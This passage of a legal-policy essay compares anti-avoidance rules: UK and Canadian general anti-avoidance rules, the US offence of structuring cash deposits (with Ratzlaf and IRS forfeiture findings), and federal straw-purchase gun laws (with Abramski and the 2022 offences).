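The panel accepted that the arrangement was meant to defeat the policy behind the tax and exploit a shortcoming in the legislation. But the failure to cover group loans was "a big and obvious matter", and the panel did not think the GAAR could fill such a gap. It also helped the taxpayer that Y charged a commercial rate of interest, that none of the steps was contrived, and that Y's loan could itself lead to a tax charge. Tax Journal's *GAAR panel delivers first opinion in favour of taxpayer* reports that the panel did not consider that M had extracted value free of income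 tax.

The GAAR Advisory Panel (2021) had reached the opposite conclusion about another way of clearing a shareholder's loan. The borrower repaid the debt by handing over a Guernsey company with £2 million of unpaid share capital. According to Tax Journal's *GAAR close company loan scheme*, the borrower had created the company for this purpose, and the panel thought it contrived to create £2 million of value within days.

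The 2022 opinion is hard to reconcile with the examples in HMRC's guidance, where HMRC states that the GAAR will apply to a taxpayer who exploits a loophole in a targeted anti-avoidance rule to obtain a clearly unintended benefit. The two can be consistent if a small oversight differs from a major omission, but a taxpayer is then safer using a large gap than a small one. This makes some sense, because legislators can easily notice and close a large gap, while a court cannot easily tell whether they left it open on purpose.

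### A remedy that recalculates tax

A court that applies a GAAR recalculates what the taxpayer owes but does not convict anyone. In *Deans Knight*, the court refused the deductions, so the company owed tax on its investment income as if Forbes's old losses were not available. The company had complied with section 111(5), and the ruling did not change that.

Under the UK rule, HMRC makes "just and reasonable" adjustments to cancel the tax advantage, and has to justify them if the taxpayer appeals. HMRC accepts that the right adjustment is not always the one that raises the most tax. An adjustment may also leave someone else paying too much, for instance if HMRC treats a payment as one person's income when another person has already paid tax on it. Anyone affected has 12 months from the final decision to claim a matching reduction, and HMRC cannot use the claim to increase anyone's tax.

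The UK's GAAR originally carried no penalty of its own. For arrangements made since 15 September 2016, a taxpayer who claims a tax advantage that HMRC cancels under the GAAR also owes a penalty of 60% of that advantage. A taxpayer whose abusive scheme would have saved £100,000 now owes the £100,000 in tax plus a £60,000 penalty.

### Canada's 2024 amendments and the evidence on deterrence

Canada has also made its GAAR stricter. *GAAR in 2024 and Beyond* (MacDonald, 2024) describes the changes as they stood in Bill C-59, shortly before it became law. Previously, taxpayers could avoid the GAAR by showing that a transaction was primarily for purposes other than tax. Now it can apply if obtaining the tax benefit was *one of* the main purposes. A significant lack of economic substance "tends to indicate" abuse but is not conclusive. The bill also adds a penalty of 25% of the avoided tax, which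 taxpayers can generally avoid by disclosing the transaction to the authorities. If they do not disclose it, the government has three more years to reassess them. Most of the changes apply to transactions from 1 January 2024.

Lawyers disagreed about how much would change. MacDonald expected more disputes and criticised the penalty because it applies without a finding of fault, even in cases where judges might disagree about abuse. Suarez, who had written the Canadian Chamber of Commerce's submission on the amendments, thought most of them only restated existing case law. He made an exception for the penalty, which he feared could make judges reluctant to find abuse.

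The tax scholar Geoffrey Loomer has since told members of the Parliament elected in 2025 that it is too early to know whether courts will decide cases differently. He nevertheless welcomed the penalty in his testimony, which openparliament.ca reproduces. Before 2024, a taxpayer who lost a GAAR case paid the tax that would have been due anyway, plus interest, so taxpayers had little reason not to try.

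A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a scheme saves an amount of tax T, the authorities defeat it with probability p, and the penalty is a fraction r of the tax. If we ignore interest and advisers' fees, the taxpayer's expected gain is:

(1 − p)T − prT

This is positive whenever p is less than 1/(1 + r). With no penalty, any chance of success makes the scheme worth trying. With Canada's 25% penalty, it is worth trying if the authorities have less than an 80% chance of defeating it. With the UK's 60% penalty, that figure falls to 62.5%. Taxpayers also pay fees and worry about publicity, so a lower chance of defeat will deter some of them.

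These percentages are high compared with the government's record. MacDonald counted almost 500 Canadian court decisions that had considered the GAAR by March 2024, including six from the Supreme Court, and the government had won about half. That does not give a typical scheme an even chance, because some schemes never come to the authorities' attention and others are so weak that the taxpayer settles before trial.

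Wins in court also don't show how much avoidance a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) prevents. HMRC says the UK rule's main aim is deterrence, and a scheme that an adviser abandons for fear of the GAAR never reaches a court or the panel. To measure deterrence, a researcher would need to compare similar taxpayers with and without a GAAR, or before and after a change such as Canada's penalty. Loomer gave the parliamentarians informed opinion rather than a measurement, telling them that academic commentators, in particular Brian Arnold, who has followed the Canadian rule from the beginning, generally think it has not achieved what Parliament intended.

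### The objection from legal certainty

Critics of GAARs argue that people should be able to work out from the law what they owe. In a British case from the 1930s, the Duke of Westminster paid his gardener in a way that reduced his tax. The House of Lords let him keep the saving on the principle that people may arrange their affairs to owe less, which Judge Hand had also accepted in *Gregory*. A GAAR limits this freedom, and taxpayers may not learn where the limit lies until a judge decides their case years later.

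Canada's new preamble may add to the problem, because it refers to the "fairness of the tax system" as well as taxpayers' need for certainty. Romano and Pitch (2024), in *All's Fair in Love and Taxes*, doubt that anyone can apply a fairness standard consistently. They quote Marshall Rothstein, who wrote an earlier leading judgment on the GAAR, as saying "I don't even understand what fairness means in the tax context."

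Rowe replied in *Deans Knight* that the GAAR affects only a small number of transactions, mostly by people with expert advisers who can judge the risk. The company's prospectus had warned investors that the tax authority might successfully challenge its deductions. Côté was unimpressed, since companies routinely include such warnings. Rowe also pointed out that the abuse "must be clear", so the taxpayer should win in a doubtful case. The UK's double reasonableness test offers similar protection.

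The government also reduces uncertainty by publishing anonymised versions of the advisory panel's opinions. An adviser can compare the loan from a subsidiary with the specially created Guernsey company and get a fair idea of what the panel objects to. HMRC also publishes worked examples with the panel's approval. Many cover safe choices, such as giving assets to one's children early to reduce inheritance tax, or taking a 10-year lease with an option to renew to avoid the higher tax on a 20-year lease. Where a statute sets a precise boundary, HMRC accepts that taxpayers may stay just inside it if they do so without contrivance. But it warns that the examples are not blanket approval of similar transactions, and that additional artificial steps could make an acceptable plan abusive.

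Advance rulings could give a firmer answer. The taxpayer describes a planned transaction, and the tax authority states how it will treat the transaction. But a taxpayer with an aggressive plan has good reason not to ask. Before 1988, the Canadian government learned about some loopholes from ruling requests and then closed them.

Suarez would rather have the government explain its aims when it passes a law. He believes that one more sentence in the official notes to section 111(5), stating that its policy extends to the functional equivalent of legal control, could have prevented most of the litigation over loss trading. Such an explanation is easy to add and would help honest taxpayers, but it works only for substitute routes that the drafters can foresee. Parliament adopted a general rule partly because it could not foresee every such route.

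None of these measures removes the uncertainty, so much depends on the consequences of a mistake. A taxpayer who misjudges the line loses little if they only have to pay the ordinary tax. The objection is stronger against a penalty of 25% or 60%, and it would be stronger still against a criminal conviction.

### The conditions for a general rule

To apply a GAAR, a court must be able to identify the law's aim from the legislation and its history. In *Deans Knight*, the judges could draw on decades of amendments and debates, including a 1963 speech in which the finance minister described the trade in loss-making companies as "the very thing we are trying to stop". Even so, they disagreed about what Parliament had wanted. If a law is new, or its supporters wanted different things from it, a court would have much less evidence of its aim.

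The authorities also need a baseline that they can restore. In tax, this is the amount that the taxpayer would have owed without the abusive arrangement. Canadian courts sometimes work it out from what the taxpayer might reasonably have done instead. The remedy can come late because money is easy to repay with interest. Matco signed its agreement in 2008 and the Supreme Court gave its final ruling in 2023, a delay that would be too long for a rule against irreversible harm.

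Finally, a body has to judge what counts as abuse, and both sides have to trust it enough to accept its decisions. The UK panel gained some credibility when it ruled against HMRC in 2022. Such a body also needs time for each case. Allison Blackler, a Canadian tax lawyer writing in the same newsletter as MacDonald, warned that the 2024 amendments could overload the committee of officials that reviews proposed GAAR assessments. The committee had no permanent membership and met only when a case came up.

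## Offences of splitting transactions to avoid a reporting threshold

A numerical threshold avoids much of the uncertainty of a GAAR, because anyone can tell whether a sum exceeds $10,000. But it is easy to get around by splitting a large sum. The United States protects its threshold for reporting cash transactions in two ways. An *aggregation rule* adds related transactions together before comparing them with the threshold, regardless of the customer's intent. A separate criminal offence punishes *structuring*, which means splitting or arranging transactions to avoid the report. The offence applies even if the money is lawful.

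### The duty to report and the aggregation rule

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and Treasury regulations, a bank that handles more than $10,000 in cash for a customer must file a currency transaction report. Investigators use these reports to look for money laundering, tax evasion and other crimes. Large cash deposits are legal, and only the bank has to report them, so a customer who splits a deposit breaches no reporting duty.

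*Aggregation*, a section of the federal government's online code of regulations (the eCFR), covers the simplest kind of splitting. A bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank must total cash paid in and cash taken out separately, and include transactions at all its domestic branches.

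The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the reports, applies the rule to a money-transfer company in *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003). A customer gave $7,000 in cash to each of two of the company's agents on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the company knew about both, so it had to report them whether the customer was sending the money to one person or two.

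Splitting cash between companies is harder to judge. An earlier ruling, FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001), concerned a man whose three businesses sold and serviced cash machines and had separate accounts at the same bank. FinCEN said that common ownership alone did not justify adding their withdrawals together. But one account paid all three businesses' wages, and when any account ran short, staff drew on the others. FinCEN concluded that the businesses did not operate independently and told the bank to treat them as one person.

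The rule depends on what the bank knows, so a bank might prefer not to find out. The version for casinos, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Aggregation*, guards against this by treating a casino as knowing whatever its employees learn in the course of their work, including from its books and logs.

Even a careful bank will miss deposits that are split across days or across banks. A customer who deposits $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Tuesday stays below the threshold on both days. If the customer instead deposits $9,500 at each of two banks on the same day, neither bank knows about the other deposit.

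### The offence in section 5324

Until 1986, no U.S. federal statute specifically prohibited splitting transactions to avoid a reporting threshold. Prosecutors relied on general laws against concealing facts from a federal agency and against causing someone else to commit an offence. Some appeals courts accepted this approach, including in a case where the defendant had used several names to turn about $185,200 in cash into some 21 cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000. Other courts refused to convict, in some cases because customers had no legal duty to avoid splitting their transactions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, these refusals made it difficult to prosecute people who laundered drug money this way.

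Congress responded with section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code. The current text, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, forbids anyone to structure a transaction, or to attempt or assist in it, "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. FinCEN's regulations define structuring to include cash transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days. The offence therefore covers transactions split across days or banks that the aggregation rule misses, but the government has to prove that the customer split them to evade reporting.

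### Ratzlaf v. United States

It was unclear how much the customer had to know until the US Supreme Court decided *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 debt playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada. A week later he came back with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment over $10,000, but could take a cashier's check for the full amount without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to nearby banks.

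The banks told Ratzlaf they too had to report large cash transactions. He then bought $9,500 cashier's checks, each from a different bank, and used them to pay $76,000 of the debt. At some banks he and his wife each tried to buy a check, but they cancelled when staff said the bank would have to file a report. The aggregation rule worked at those banks, but the Ratzlafs could go to another one.

Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the cash to avoid the reports, but his defence was that he had not known this was illegal. The government did not allege that the cash came from crime. At the time, section 5324 defined the offence, while a separate section punished anyone "willfully violating" any of the reporting laws. The trial judge told the jury that the government did not have to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was unlawful. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him and sentenced him to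 prison.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four, holding that the government had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, reasoned that section 5324 already required a purpose of evading the report, so "willfully" would be redundant unless it required something more. Appeals courts had read the same word in a similar way for other reporting offences.

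The government argued that nobody structures cash innocently, so intending to evade a report was wrongful enough. Ginsburg disagreed, reasoning that a small-business owner might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might fear that a report would lead burglars to their cash, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. She also cited an 1873 decision in which the Court said that a person could lawfully avoid a two-cent tax on checks of $20 or more by writing two $10 checks.

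In his dissent, Justice Harry Blackmun relied on the principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse. He argued that anyone guilty of structuring must know that the law regulates large cash transactions, so they have some warning. He also rejected the comparison with tax, because legislators expect people to respond to tax thresholds and the tax system still works when they do, whereas a customer who avoids a cash report deprives the government of all the information the report was meant to provide. Blackmun predicted that the majority's test would make prosecution difficult or impossible in most cases. Ginsburg replied that juries could infer knowledge from a defendant's behaviour.

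Blackmun had the better evidence of what Congress wanted. A Senate report on the 1986 law gave the example of a person who buys two $9,000 checks to keep the banks from filing reports. It described that person as liable without mentioning whether they knew that splitting the transaction was illegal. Nine other federal appeals courts had also required only that the person intended to avoid the report. Ginsburg's concern about fair warning was still reasonable, because the Treasury had considered making banks tell their customers about the offence and then dropped the idea.

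His prediction was partly right. According to the Department of Justice, agents in pending cases had generally not collected evidence that defendants knew structuring was illegal, and prosecutors had to drop many of those cases. People already convicted asked the courts to overturn their convictions. On 23 September 1994, eight months after the decision, Congress removed the word "willfully" for this offence and gave section 5324 its own penalties.

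### What the government must prove now

Since that change, the government has had to prove that the defendant:

- structured a cash transaction;
- knew that the financial institution had to report cash transactions over $10,000;
- intended to evade that report.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction* confirms that prosecutors no longer need to prove that the defendant knew structuring was a crime. The money does not have to come from crime either. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the defendant structured transactions while breaking another federal law or as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

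The aggregation rule and the offence can give different answers about the same deposits:

| Cash deposits | Must the bank file a currency transaction report? | Is the customer guilty of structuring? |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 and $5,000 at one bank on the same day, with no thought of the report | Yes, if it knows about both | No |
| $6,000 and $5,000 at one bank on the same day, to avoid the report | Yes, if it knows about both | Yes |
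| $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Tuesday, to avoid the report | No | Yes |
| $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Tuesday, because a shop took that much each day | No | No |

The offence requires that the customer wanted to prevent the report, whatever their reason. Ginsburg's business owner who fears an audit would now probably be guilty. A shopkeeper who never carries more than $9,500 for fear of robbery would not be guilty, even if their bank statements looked the same.

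### Seizures of lawful money

People who structure lawful money can also lose it without facing a criminal charge. In *civil forfeiture*, the government takes property involved in an offence. It can seize a bank account if a judge finds probable cause, but to keep the money it must show that structuring more likely than not occurred. Forfeiture had never required proof of a "willful" violation, so *Ratzlaf* did not protect people against it.

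The main evidence about how the government used this power is *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). TIGTA examined investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had used civil forfeiture and structuring was the main ground. It drew a random sample of 306 from 431 such investigations and later dropped five that did not fit.

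TIGTA could tell where the money came from in 278 cases. In 252 of them (91%), it found no evidence that the money came from crime or that the owner was using it for any other illegal activity. Most of these owners were businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. The IRS established tax violations in only 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, owners forfeited $17.1 million.

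TIGTA left out criminal forfeitures and cases that investigators brought mainly as money laundering, so the 91% figure does not describe structuring in general. Some tax evasion probably also went unnoticed, since the IRS generally did not refer these cases for audit. But the IRS ran its seizure programme to disrupt criminal enterprises, and most of these seizures did not disrupt any.

Agents usually relied on patterns in bank records. TIGTA obtained seizure documents for 235 investigations, and 89% of these listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, which looks suspicious. However, 29% also listed some above $10,000, which suggests that those customers did not always mind being reported. Only six files showed that anyone had interviewed the owner before the seizure.

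Agents' later interviews with the owners gave mixed support for the seizures. Of 229 owners, 141 (62%) knew that cash transactions over $10,000 required some kind of form and admitted keeping theirs below that amount. Even these admissions did not always prove that the owner meant to evade the report. In 54 interviews, owners gave explanations such as ordinary business deposits or restrictions in an insurance policy, and in 43 of those cases TIGTA found no evidence that agents had considered the explanation. TIGTA was sometimes generous to the owners, though, and also accepted as reasonable a wish to avoid the "hassle" of the forms, which is arguably what the statute forbids.

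Very few owners went to court, and only one of the 252 took her case to judgment. She won because the government had missed a filing deadline. In 37 investigations, the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute if the owner settled the forfeiture case. An owner who has lost their working capital and might face prison has good reason to accept such an offer, even if they have a strong defence.

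In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawful money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. The number of investigations with such civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015. From June 2016 the IRS sent about 1,860 letters inviting owners to petition for the return of forfeited money, and it had received 454 petitions by the time of TIGTA's report. TIGTA wanted the IRS to simply return the money in the 231 cases, since some owners might be reluctant to deal with the government again. In a reply quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, Richard Weber, the head of IRS criminal investigation, said that the IRS had never broken the law, because the statute does not distinguish between legal and illegal money. He was right about the statute, so a later chief could have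 reversed the policy.

Congress made the restriction permanent in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The Act adopted the main limits in the RESPECT Act, a bipartisan bill that members had reintroduced a few days after TIGTA's report (Money Laundering News, 2017). The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another crime. It must try to notify owners within 30 days, and they can ask for a prompt court hearing. These limits apply only to seizures by the IRS. Congress did not change the offence itself, so prosecutors can still charge a person who structures lawful money.

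### Reporting guidance and the threshold since 2025

Banks must also file suspicious activity reports, which can start a structuring investigation. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the banking regulators in October, explains when suspected structuring requires one. A bank has to file only if the transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade a report. Transactions close to $10,000 are not enough by themselves, and a bank need not record why it decided against filing.

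The guidance did not change the law, but it discourages banks from reporting customers on the kind of evidence that had supported many of the IRS seizures. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* notes that Treasury Under Secretary John Hurley had called the time and money spent on reports of suspected structuring by legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary. A bank rarely knows a customer's purpose, so if it waits for clearer signs, it will report fewer innocent shopkeepers but may also miss some launderers.

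The general threshold was still $10,000 in mid-August 2026. A month later, PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering higher thresholds and might take into account how long a bank has known a customer. A Senate bill, the STREAMLINE Act, would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (2025), from Senator Kennedy's office. BillTrack50's *STREAMLINE Act* (2025) lists the bill as in committee. A higher threshold would reduce structuring because fewer people would have a report to avoid.

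Near the Mexican border, the government has lowered the reporting threshold. Some money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico must now report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 (Blankenship, 2026, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*). Section 5324 also covers attempts to evade these local orders, so a customer there could commit the offence by splitting $1,500 into two payments of $750 to avoid a report.

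### The EU's limit on cash payments

From 10 July 2027, the European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation of 2024 will bar businesses that sell goods or services from making or accepting cash payments above €10,000. It will rely on adding payments together instead of proving purpose. Member states can set lower limits. The limit does not apply to payments between private individuals who are not acting professionally, or to bank deposits.

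A business must count several payments together if they appear to be linked. Suppose a dealer sells a car for €24,000 and takes three cash payments of €8,000, a month apart. The dealer breaks the rule even if the buyer paid in instalments only because they were short of money. An American prosecutor, by contrast, would have to prove that a buyer charged with structuring meant to prevent a report.

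The United States has a similar rule for businesses other than banks, although it requires a report and does not ban the payment. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a business must add together cash instalments for one sale or for related sales. This works better for a car dealer than it would for a bank, because the instalments all pay for the same car, while a bank customer's deposits on different days may be unrelated.

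The word "linked" can still be hard to apply. If a restaurant pays a wholesaler €3,000 in cash every week, the payments have the same parties and much the same purpose, but each is for a different delivery. A fixed period, such as the American business day, makes the answer more predictable but also lets customers work out how long to wait between transactions.

### Whether the offence deters splitting

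Enforcement figures reveal little about whether the offence deters people. TRAC's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, part of a collection of federal enforcement records, lists only four convictions under section 5324 in fiscal year 2026, though the count may not cover the whole year. So few convictions could mean that people rarely structure cash, or that the government rarely prosecutes those who do. The fall in seizures after 2014 is also weak evidence of deterrence, because it followed a change in IRS policy.

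TIGTA's interviews suggest that the offence may not deter some people because they don't know about it. Some owners said that a friend or someone at their bank had advised them to stay below $10,000, as if this were an ordinary way to save paperwork. In 1994 Congress made convictions easier by removing the need to prove that defendants knew splitting was illegal, but it did nothing to inform customers that it was a crime.

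A better test would look at the amounts people deposit. If many customers split their cash, there should be unusually many transactions just below the threshold and unusually few just above it. Researchers could check this by comparing payments just below $1,000 at businesses covered by the border order with those at similar businesses elsewhere. That would show how much people respond to a reporting threshold. To measure the effect of the offence itself, they would need a place or period in which splitting was legal but the reporting duty was the same, as was arguably the case in parts of the United States before 1987.

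### Conditions for aggregation and structuring rules

Aggregation requires a numerical threshold and a decision about what to add, for whom and over what period. A longer period catches more deliberate splitting but also more ordinary business. A shop that deposits $2,500 a day stays far below a daily threshold of $10,000 but would exceed a weekly threshold of the same amount.

Some intermediary must also be able to see the smaller transactions and connect them with one person. A bank can do this across its own branches, but not across other banks. The intermediary must be willing to do it as well. In Ratzlaf's case, the casino instead told him how to avoid a report and drove him to the banks, and the government prosecuted the employee who went with him.

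Where no intermediary can add up the transactions, the authorities have to prove that the person split them to avoid the reporting threshold. A cancelled transaction or a remark to a bank clerk can be good evidence of this, as Ratzlaf's case shows, but a series of $9,500 deposits is ambiguous. A rule that ignores purpose avoids this problem but will sometimes catch people who were not trying to avoid reporting. That matters little if the bank only files an extra form, but much more if somebody faces a penalty or loses the money in their account.

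## Bans on buying a gun on another person's behalf

Licensed gun dealers in the US ask customers directly whether they are buying for someone else, and a customer who lies commits a crime. The question is meant to catch the *straw purchaser*, a person who buys something in their own name on behalf of the real buyer. US banks, by contrast, have to infer from a customer's behaviour whether they are avoiding a report.

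### The check at the counter

The Gun Control Act of 1968 bars several groups from buying or owning guns, including felons (people convicted of serious crimes) and users of illegal drugs. The law relies mainly on licensed dealers to keep guns from these people. With limited exceptions, a customer must come to the shop in person. The dealer checks photo identification, records the customer's name, age and place of residence, and runs the name through a national background-check system. The dealer also keeps the paperwork so that police who find the gun at a crime scene can trace it to the buyer.

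A straw purchaser defeats both the check and the record. Suppose a man with a felony conviction gives a friend $500 and waits outside the shop. The friend passes the check, the dealer files the friend's name, and the felon gets the gun without being checked or recorded. If police later recover the gun, the dealer's record will lead them to the friend, who may not be able to help them. One straw purchaser bought military-style rifles for a man known only as "El Mano", and some of them turned up among Mexican gang members.

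Federal law is much looser about second-hand guns, which a private owner can usually sell without a background check. Since 1986, however, it has been a crime for a private owner to sell a gun to anyone they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, is prohibited from having one. The dealer's check therefore matters a great deal, because it may be the only one.

### A false answer as the crime

Until 2022, prosecutors often had to charge straw purchasers with lying rather than with the purchase itself. Customers fill in Form 4473, designed by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which regulates gun dealers. They must state whether they are the "actual transferee/buyer". Under the form's warning, a person acquiring the gun on someone else's behalf is not. In an example from the instructions, Mr Smith gives Mr Jones the money to buy a gun for him, so Mr Jones must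 answer "no" and the dealer must refuse the sale.

A false "yes" can break two laws. One bans false statements to a dealer about any fact "material to the lawfulness of the sale", meaning one that affects whether the dealer may sell the gun. The other bans false statements about information that dealers must keep in their records, whether or not it is material.

This makes a straw purchase easier to prove than structuring. The government has the customer's signed answer to a direct question, and it needs to show only that the customer knew the answer was false, not why the customer bought the gun for someone else. But the more serious charge requires a material lie, and it was unclear whether a lie could be material if the real buyer was allowed to own a gun.

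### Abramski v. United States

Bruce Abramski, a former police officer, offered to buy a Glock 19 handgun for his uncle, Angel Alvarez, because he thought his old police identification would get him a discount. Alvarez sent him a $400 cheque with "Glock 19 handgun" written on it. Two days later Abramski went to a licensed dealer, stated on the form that he was the actual buyer, passed the background check and bought the gun. He then deposited the cheque, transferred the gun to Alvarez at a licensed dealership and got a receipt. Federal agents found the receipt while searching his home about a different crime. Abramski pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal, and the judge sentenced him to five years' probation.

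Both men could lawfully own guns. On appeal, Abramski argued that the law applied only to the person at the counter, so the dealer could have sold him the gun even if he had told the truth. No court had ever accepted this argument. The National Rifle Association and the 26 states that supported him backed only his narrower argument, that a lie about the real buyer is immaterial if that person could lawfully have bought the gun.

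In *Abramski v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court rejected both arguments by five votes to four. The statute requires dealers to check the "person" or "transferee" but does not specify who that is when one person buys for another. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, chose the reading under which the check would serve its purpose. If those terms meant the straw purchaser, dealers would check and record the wrong person. The requirement to appear in person would also be pointless, since any buyer could send a deliveryman. Kagan cited *Gregory v. Helvering*, among other cases, to show that courts commonly look past the nominal parties to a transaction.

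Kagan also rejected the narrower argument. A dealer who knew the truth would have had to stop the sale, because Alvarez had not come to the shop, shown identification or gone through a background check. It made no difference that he would have passed. Congress left it to dealers to find out whether a buyer would pass, and they can use the background-check system, unlike straw purchasers. She added that some people who may lawfully own guns still have reasons to hide their purchases, such as a man who had used straw purchasers to build a secret arsenal for an attack on the federal government.

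Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, joined by three others. He argued that, in ordinary English, a shop sells goods to the person who comes in, pays and takes them away. If he gave his son $10 to buy milk and eggs, he wrote, nobody would say that the shop had sold them to Scalia himself. Kagan replied that if she sent her brother to buy an iPhone with her money, ordinary usage would not settle which of them had bought it.

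Scalia had better evidence in ATF's own history. In the years after 1968, the agency thought a dealer could sell to a straw purchaser even if the real buyer was prohibited from owning a gun. By 1979 it objected only to purchases for prohibited people, and it adopted its current view only in the 1990s. Kagan answered that courts, not agencies, interpret criminal laws. That is true, but ATF's practice over some 25 years still suggests that Scalia's reading of the statute is reasonable.

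Kagan's argument is very strong when the real buyer is a felon, and Scalia left open whether a lie would be material if the straw purchaser knew the buyer was a felon. The argument is weaker for a purchase like Abramski's, where the real buyer could legally own a gun. But if the law excused lies when the real buyer was eligible, straw purchasers would have to judge who was eligible, and many would not know.

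### Reading criminal laws narrowly

Scalia also relied on the *rule of lenity*, under which a court resolves ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. In 1820 Chief Justice John Marshall based the rule on the law's concern for individual rights and on the principle that the legislature, not the courts, decides what to punish. A court should therefore not treat an act as a crime merely because it is as bad as the acts the statute lists, or closely resembles them.

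The reasoning in *Deans Knight* is therefore hard to apply in criminal law, because it has courts treat an act the statute does not list as if it were listed when the two are functionally equivalent.

The justices disagreed about how much doubt the rule of lenity requires. Scalia would apply it whenever a reasonable doubt remains after a court has used all the legitimate tools of interpretation. Kagan would apply it only if a "grievous ambiguity" remains after the court has considered the statute's text, structure, history and purpose. She admitted that the text was somewhat ambiguous but thought its structure, history and purpose resolved the ambiguity. Under her approach, lenity will rarely help a defendant who has found a way around a law with an obvious aim. Scalia objected that a court could always defeat the rule by attributing a broad enough crime-fighting purpose to the statute.

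Lenity also helps ensure that people have fair warning of what is illegal, but Abramski had ample warning. The form stated in bold type that he was not the actual buyer, and he signed a statement acknowledging that a false answer was a crime. Waldemar Ratzlaf got no such warning before he split his cash between banks.

The form does not address Scalia's other concern, because ATF, not Congress, wrote the question. The majority upheld the records charge partly because regulations require dealers to keep every completed form. Scalia wrote that, on this reasoning, a customer would commit a federal crime by lying about their favourite colour if officials asked for it. Kagan declined to rule on that example because the buyer's identity is central to a gun sale.

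### Gifts and resales

A customer who buys a gun as a genuine gift is the actual buyer, and so is one who buys a gun for personal use and sells it later. The government conceded in *Abramski* that a customer may even resell a gun immediately, and its guidance allowed someone to buy a gun as a raffle prize and give it to the winner without another check. Scalia asked why a law with so many acknowledged gaps could not also have one for Abramski.

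Kagan answered that Alvarez had taken part in the dealer's sale, because he had arranged in advance to pay for the gun, receive it and own it, and had merely sent his nephew to the counter. Someone who receives a gun as a gift or buys one used deals with its owner, not with a dealer. Congress chose to regulate dealers closely and leave private transfers largely alone, and she saw no reason for that choice to weaken the rules for dealers.

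The distinction is workable but narrow. Abramski could have bought the Glock with his own money, without any agreement, and sold it to his uncle a week later for $400. His uncle would have ended up with the same gun at the same price, but Abramski's answer on the form would probably have been true. In the real case, the cheque showed that they had an agreement beforehand. When justices asked about less clear examples, the government's lawyer said the outcome would depend on whether the customer had bought the gun on someone else's behalf.

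Two people could try to exploit this by leaving their agreement unspoken. The straw purchaser would then have to buy the gun with their own money and trust the other person to repay them. A hired stranger is unlikely to do that, though a relative or partner might.

### The offences added in 2022

Congress made straw purchasing a crime in its own right in June 2022, as part of the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act. Section 932, which appears in the United States Code's *Straw purchasing of firearms* (2023), forbids anyone to knowingly buy a gun for another person, or at that person's request, if they know or have reasonable cause to believe that the other person:

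- is prohibited from having a gun;
- intends to use or pass on the gun in furtherance of a felony, terrorism or drug trafficking;
- intends to pass it on to somebody in either of those groups.

The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison. It rises to 25 years if the straw purchaser knows or has reasonable cause to believe that someone will use the gun to commit a felony, an act of terrorism or a drug-trafficking crime.

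The "reasonable cause to believe" standard makes it harder for a straw purchaser to avoid liability by not asking questions. If a man says he cannot buy a gun himself because of "some trouble with the police", a friend who buys one for him may be guilty even without knowing about any conviction.

Section 932 does not cover what Abramski did, because his uncle could own a gun and had no known criminal plans. Someone who did the same today would still be guilty only of making a false statement. In other ways the new offence is wider than the old one. As worded, it does not require a false answer, a purchase from a licensed dealer or payment by the other person. Dineen Baker, an ATF lawyer writing in a Justice Department journal in 2024, notes an exception for genuine gifts, but it comes from the instructions on Form 4473. Under the wording of section 932, buying a gun as a present for a brother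 would probably be an offence if the buyer knew that the brother was a felon.

A companion offence, section 933 of the United States Code (*Trafficking in firearms*, 2023), applies to anyone who transfers a gun knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe, that the recipient would commit a felony by having it. Recipients are also guilty if they know or have reasonable cause to believe that receiving it is a felony. The maximum sentence is again 15 years, and a single gun is enough for a conviction.

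Baker describes an early prosecution in Des Moines, Iowa. Dontavius Sharkey, a gang member with a felony conviction, recruited Marissa Morgan, who bought pistols for him from three dealers in under a month. Each time she falsely stated that she was the actual buyer. Sharkey turned one of the pistols into a machine gun. Morgan was guilty of straw purchasing, and Sharkey was guilty of conspiring in it even though he had not bought the pistols from the dealers himself. He was also convicted of a machine-gun offense, and his combined sentence was at least 30 years.

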